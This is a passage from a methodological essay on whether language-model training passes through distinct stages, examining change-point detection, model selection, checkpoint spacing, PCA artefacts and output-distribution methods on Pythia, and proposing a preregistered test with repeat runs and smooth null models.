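The alternatives to S include structures with no boundaries, in which every measure changes smoothly. If S and one of these alternatives imply the same distribution of data, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

For example, Song and colleagues reported a jump in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so a sudden jump at step 400 and a steady rise between them could produce the same values at both checkpoints. Measuring those two checkpoints on more documents would not help distinguish these cases, but adding a checkpoint at step 384 would.

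Detecting a change is much easier than identifying a stage. It only requires evidence against the hypothesis that nothing changed, and that hypothesis is nearly always false during training. To interpret a change, researchers also have to say what the network learned. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) treats detection and interpretation as one task. It applies change-point methods to the gap between a model's scores on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and interprets each detected point as a "qualitative transition" in the model's ability to tell them apart.

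One of those methods, CUSUM, compares the average before and after every candidate point. In its standard form, for n checkpoints, the statistic is

C(k) = √(k × (n − k) / n) × |mean of the first k values − mean of the rest|

On a straight line, the difference between the two means is the same for every k, so C peaks halfway along. With enough checkpoints or little enough noise, the peak will be statistically significant even though the slope doesn't change there.

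### One curve with several transitions

A measured curve with K logistic transitions has the form

y(i) = c + Σ h(k) × F((ln t(i) − m(k)) / s(k)) + e(i), summed over k from 1 to K

where F(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), t(i) is the step of checkpoint i, c is the starting level and e(i) is noise. Each transition has a height h, a midpoint m and a scale s, so the curve has 3K + 1 unknowns. Even without noise, 20 checkpoints could not determine more than six transitions.

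Noise makes the problem much harder because a change in one unknown can offset a change in another. For example, two transitions of equal height with midpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 and a scale of 0.2 are 0.41 apart in log time, less than the 0.53 they would need to form separate humps. A single transition with its midpoint near step 2,450 and a scale of 0.24 differs from their sum by less than 1 percent of the total height at every step. By comparison, a score based on 1,000 test questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when accuracy is 50 percent.

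Researchers often choose K, the number of transitions, with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that increases with better fit and drops by ln n for each extra parameter, where n is the number of checkpoints. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, so the three parameters of a second transition lower the score by about 15. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percent of the total height, the better fit from including the real second transition raises the score by less than 1. BIC would therefore almost certainly select one transition when there are two.

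The ambiguity is complete if K has no upper limit. A logistic transition with scale S is exactly equal to a continuous blend of transitions with half that scale, provided that their midpoints are spread around its own with density

1 / (π × S × cosh(m/S))

where m is the distance from the centre in log time. A single slow change with a scale of 0.4 therefore produces the same curve as a great many faster changes with a scale of 0.2. A few thousand of them would already be too close to the slow change for any realistic measurement to tell apart. This means that one smooth curve cannot decide between a gradual change in one component and the many overlapping transitions that the overlap view predicts.

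### What more measures add

Several measures together can separate transitions that a single measure cannot, if the transitions affect the measures in different proportions. Suppose one score is the sum of transitions A and B, and another is the sum of A and half of B. Subtracting the second from the first leaves half of B, and doubling the second and then subtracting the first leaves A. This gives each transition its own curve, no matter how close together they occur.

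But if the second score contains nine tenths of B instead of half, the subtraction leaves only a tenth of B. Scaling that back up gives an estimate of B with about 14 times the noise of a single score, assuming the two scores have equal and independent errors. If every measure contains A and B in the same proportions, no combination separates them, and adding more measures only makes the estimate of their sum more precise.

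Even the gain in precision is limited when measures share their noise. If the errors of every pair of measures have a correlation of r, then M measures are worth

M / (1 + (M − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred measures are worth about two. Statistics computed from the same weights or the same generated text are likely to have this problem. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, describe training with 14 statistics of a network's parameters and point out that some are mathematically linked. Agreement between such statistics is also no substitute for the synchrony test described earlier, which needs components that could have changed separately.

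### How large and how long a stage must be

Statisticians have worked out when it is possible to locate boundaries in a simpler setting. The measure has a constant average within each stage, and the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next. Let κ be the smallest shift at any boundary, Δ the smallest number of checkpoints in any stage, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Reliable location requires

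κ² × Δ / σ² > C × log n

where C is a constant. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018), in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection*, proved that when the left side is below log n, no method can guarantee to find the boundaries, even in very long series. In the worst case, every method is off by an average of at least an eighth of the series. Somewhat above that level, two standard methods work, with a typical error of about (σ²/κ²) × log n checkpoints.

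For Pythia, log n is about 5. The result holds for long series, so with C set to 1 it gives only a rough minimum for the shift:

| Stage | Checkpoints in the stage | Smallest shift, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| From step 256 to just before step 2,000 | 3 | 1.3 |
| From step 2,000 to just before step 10,000 | 8 | 0.8 |
| From step 10,000 to just before step 100,000 | 90 | 0.24 |

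The stages in the top and bottom rows each last about three doublings of the step count, but the earlier stage needs a shift more than five times as large. Errors in location also matter more early in training. Before step 1,000, an error of one checkpoint changes the estimated location by about a factor of two. Late in training, it changes the estimate by 1,000 steps, which is negligible at step 100,000.

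Real training curves violate both assumptions. They drift within stages, and their noise is correlated between checkpoints because each set of parameters is an update of the previous one. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, a long stage needs 19 times as many checkpoints to reach the same precision as with independent errors.

*The Ignition Index* found no change point in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and interprets this as a sign that larger models reorganise in a more complex way. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would have to show that the search could have found a change of a plausible size.

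### When checkpoints miss the transition

Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only the one at 4.2 billion lies inside this window. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* gives a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, and at that spacing, or at the 50 billion calculated earlier, no checkpoint would fall inside the window.

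A single checkpoint inside the window can show that a change was under way, but not how fast it was. Two transitions that are both 60 percent complete at step 2,000 illustrate this:

| | Midpoint (step) | Ratio of steps from 10 to 90 percent | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow transition | 1,980 | 1.11 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Broad transition | 1,900 | 1.74 | 1% | 60% | 97% |

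The broad transition takes five times as long in log time, but the two transitions differ by at most 3 percentage points at these checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, as Şahin and colleagues did, would put 12 checkpoints inside the window and easily separate the two transitions.

Repeat runs can partly make up for missing checkpoints. If the midpoint varies from run to run by more than the width of the narrow transition, most runs with narrow transitions will be near 0 or 100 percent at step 2,000. With broad transitions, many more runs will fall in between. Researchers would have to look at the individual runs, because the average could be 60 percent in both cases. They could also save different steps in different runs.

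### Methods that return stages whatever happened

Some methods divide a run into segments even if it has no stages. Penalised least squares, one of the two methods in the theorem above, approximates a curve by flat segments and adds a fixed penalty for each boundary. Suppose a score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over n = 100 checkpoints, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05, and the penalty per boundary is 2σ² × log n, a common choice. The best approximation has about nine segments. With 800 checkpoints over the same period, it has about 16. The method adds segments to follow the slope more closely, whereas the number of real stages should level off as checkpoints become denser.

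A hidden Markov model has the same weakness, because each state has its own fixed typical values and the model needs several states to follow a drift. Hu and colleagues fitted such models to 40 training runs of an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 dataset. They describe its learning as smooth and insensitive to the random seed, but selection by BIC gave five states, and ten when they used only one statistic, the overall size of the parameters. K-means clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints, gave 16 clusters, apparently the most they allowed. A penalty for complexity does not prevent a smooth drift from being split into states, because the comparison includes only models with different numbers of states, not a smooth curve.

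These models are more useful for comparing runs. When Hu and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, different runs took different paths through the states. The share of checkpoints in each state explained 98 percent of the variation in how long the runs took to learn the task. Such differences in path are evidence of a real difference between runs. If every run passes through the same states in the same order, however, the states may only be segments of a gradual change.

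An artefact can recur across training runs, so repeating the run does not rule one out. Van der Wal and colleagues found four nearly equal states in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. These states began at similar steps in every run, with a standard deviation of at most 3,500 steps across seeds. A procedure that divided the same steady drift into states each time would produce the same kind of agreement.

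Principal component analysis can create turning points in a similar way. It summarises a path through many dimensions by the few directions in which the path varies most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied it to a random walk, in which every step is random and nothing develops. For a long walk of n steps in a very large number of dimensions, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

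cos(π × k × t / n)

and the component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two components therefore account for about 61 and 15 percent. The first runs smoothly from one extreme to the other, while the second reverses halfway through. A plot of one against the other is a parabola, which looks like a path that changes direction at the midpoint of training.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed the training of two image classifiers, one of them the large network ResNet-50. The variance was spread across the principal components much as in a random walk with steady drift. A turn in a plot of principal components is therefore weak evidence of a stage boundary.

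Researchers can check for this artefact by shortening the series and repeating the analysis. In a random walk recorded at even intervals up to step 100,000, the second component turns at step 50,000. If they discard everything after step 60,000, the turn moves to step 30,000. A turn caused by a change in the network should stay at the same step.

### Transitions in a model's output

Researchers can also search for transitions without choosing a skill or an internal measure. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compare the texts a model generates on either side of a candidate point. For each text x, they compute the probability that it came from the left side:

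q(x) = P(left)(x) / (P(left)(x) + P(right)(x))

The main score is the average of 2q − 1 over texts from the left and of 1 − 2q over texts from the right. It is 0 if the two sides produce the same distribution of texts and 1 if a perfect classifier could always tell which side a text came from. Peaks in the score mark candidate transitions.

Arnold and colleagues tested the method by varying a number in the prompt. When asked whether a number is larger than 42, an instruction-tuned model from Mistral changed its answers sharply around 42. When Pythia models were given only a number, their output also changed sharply between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues suggest this happened because Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two. The change in output was real, but it probably isn't evidence of anything about what the models understand.

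Arnold and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia's checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart. They used 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as a question mark. With six checkpoints on each side, the average scores peaked at the start of training and near step 80,000. The parameters of one layer also changed quickly around step 80,000, which may be related.

When Arnold and colleagues compared single neighbouring checkpoints, the short prompts produced peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed at one checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been. They therefore do not count these peaks as transitions between phases.

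A longer window lets the method separate outliers from lasting changes. Suppose one checkpoint produces texts completely different from those of all the others. With one checkpoint on each side, the score is 1, the same as for a complete and permanent change. With six on each side, the outlier scores only 1/11, while the permanent change still scores 1.

The peak near step 80,000 in the longer comparison is therefore harder to dismiss, though it coincides with one of the outliers, and it is still weak evidence of a stage boundary. The method treats any local maximum as a candidate and has no smooth null model to show how high a peak must be to count as a boundary. Some peaks also moved when the prompt changed, which Arnold and colleagues take as a sign that the model learns different behaviours at different times. This fits the overlap view better than it fits a single network-wide reorganisation.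 They do not give the model's size in their account of the training experiment, so the experiment cannot count as direct evidence about models above a billion parameters.

### A test that the stage view could fail

A convincing test needs a smooth null model, repeat runs and a threshold for failure that researchers set in advance. For the early boundary in a 1-billion-parameter model, it could work like this:

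1. Researchers choose two sets of measures that share as little as possible. One set might describe the spread of internal states on web text, and the other might cover grammar and the loss on tokens that copying cannot predict. They also fix the time axis and the procedure for finding boundaries.
2. They train ten models with different seeds for 5,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 100 steps. A few additional runs with a different warm-up can show whether the schedule sets the boundary.
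3. They fit a smooth curve to each measure and add artificial noise. The noise has the same size as in the real runs and the same correlations between checkpoints and between measures. A thousand artificial data sets show how often the procedure finds boundaries where none exist.
4. They use the first set of measures in five of the runs to fix the boundary and a narrow window around it.
5. They test whether the second set of measures changes unusually fast inside that window in the other five runs.

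Researchers should use the artificial data to set how many runs must pass. If smooth curves pass the last step in 20 percent of runs, at least four of five would pass by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so researchers could declare in advance that the proposed boundary fails unless at least four of the five runs pass. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they share a schedule, so the artificial data must include any bend that the schedule produces in every run.

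A failure is informative only if a real boundary would probably have passed. Researchers can check this by planting a boundary of plausible size in the artificial data. If the planted boundary passes in 90 percent of runs, it meets the threshold of four out of five about 92 percent of the time. If it passes in only 70 percent, it misses the threshold nearly half the time, so the experiment needs more runs or better measures.

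The hardest choice is how smooth the null model should be. A very stiff curve will fail to fit almost any training run, so nearly every run will appear to have stages. A very flexible curve can reproduce the proposed boundary, and then nothing will count as a stage. One reasonable limit is that every change in the null model must take at least two doublings of the step count, but researchers should report the result for several limits. They also need a second null model in which each measure has sharp transitions at independent dates, as the overlap view predicts. Rejecting the smooth model would be evidence only that the transitions are sharp, so researchers should test the second model for evidence that they happen together.

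Setting the predictions in advance matters because almost any pattern can be explained afterwards. *The Ignition Index* reports that three of its four preregistered hypotheses were not confirmed in the predicted direction, then offers explanations for the patterns that appeared instead. Those explanations may be right, but testing them requires new data.

The ten main runs would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, based on the earlier estimate of 230 per run. Repeat runs of larger models take more compute but are also possible. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models that another group trained on 210 billion tokens with different seeds. The 21 checkpoints analysed from that set are not public. If they are evenly spaced, they are about 10 billion tokens apart, too far apart to test the early boundary but close enough to test some of the later ones.
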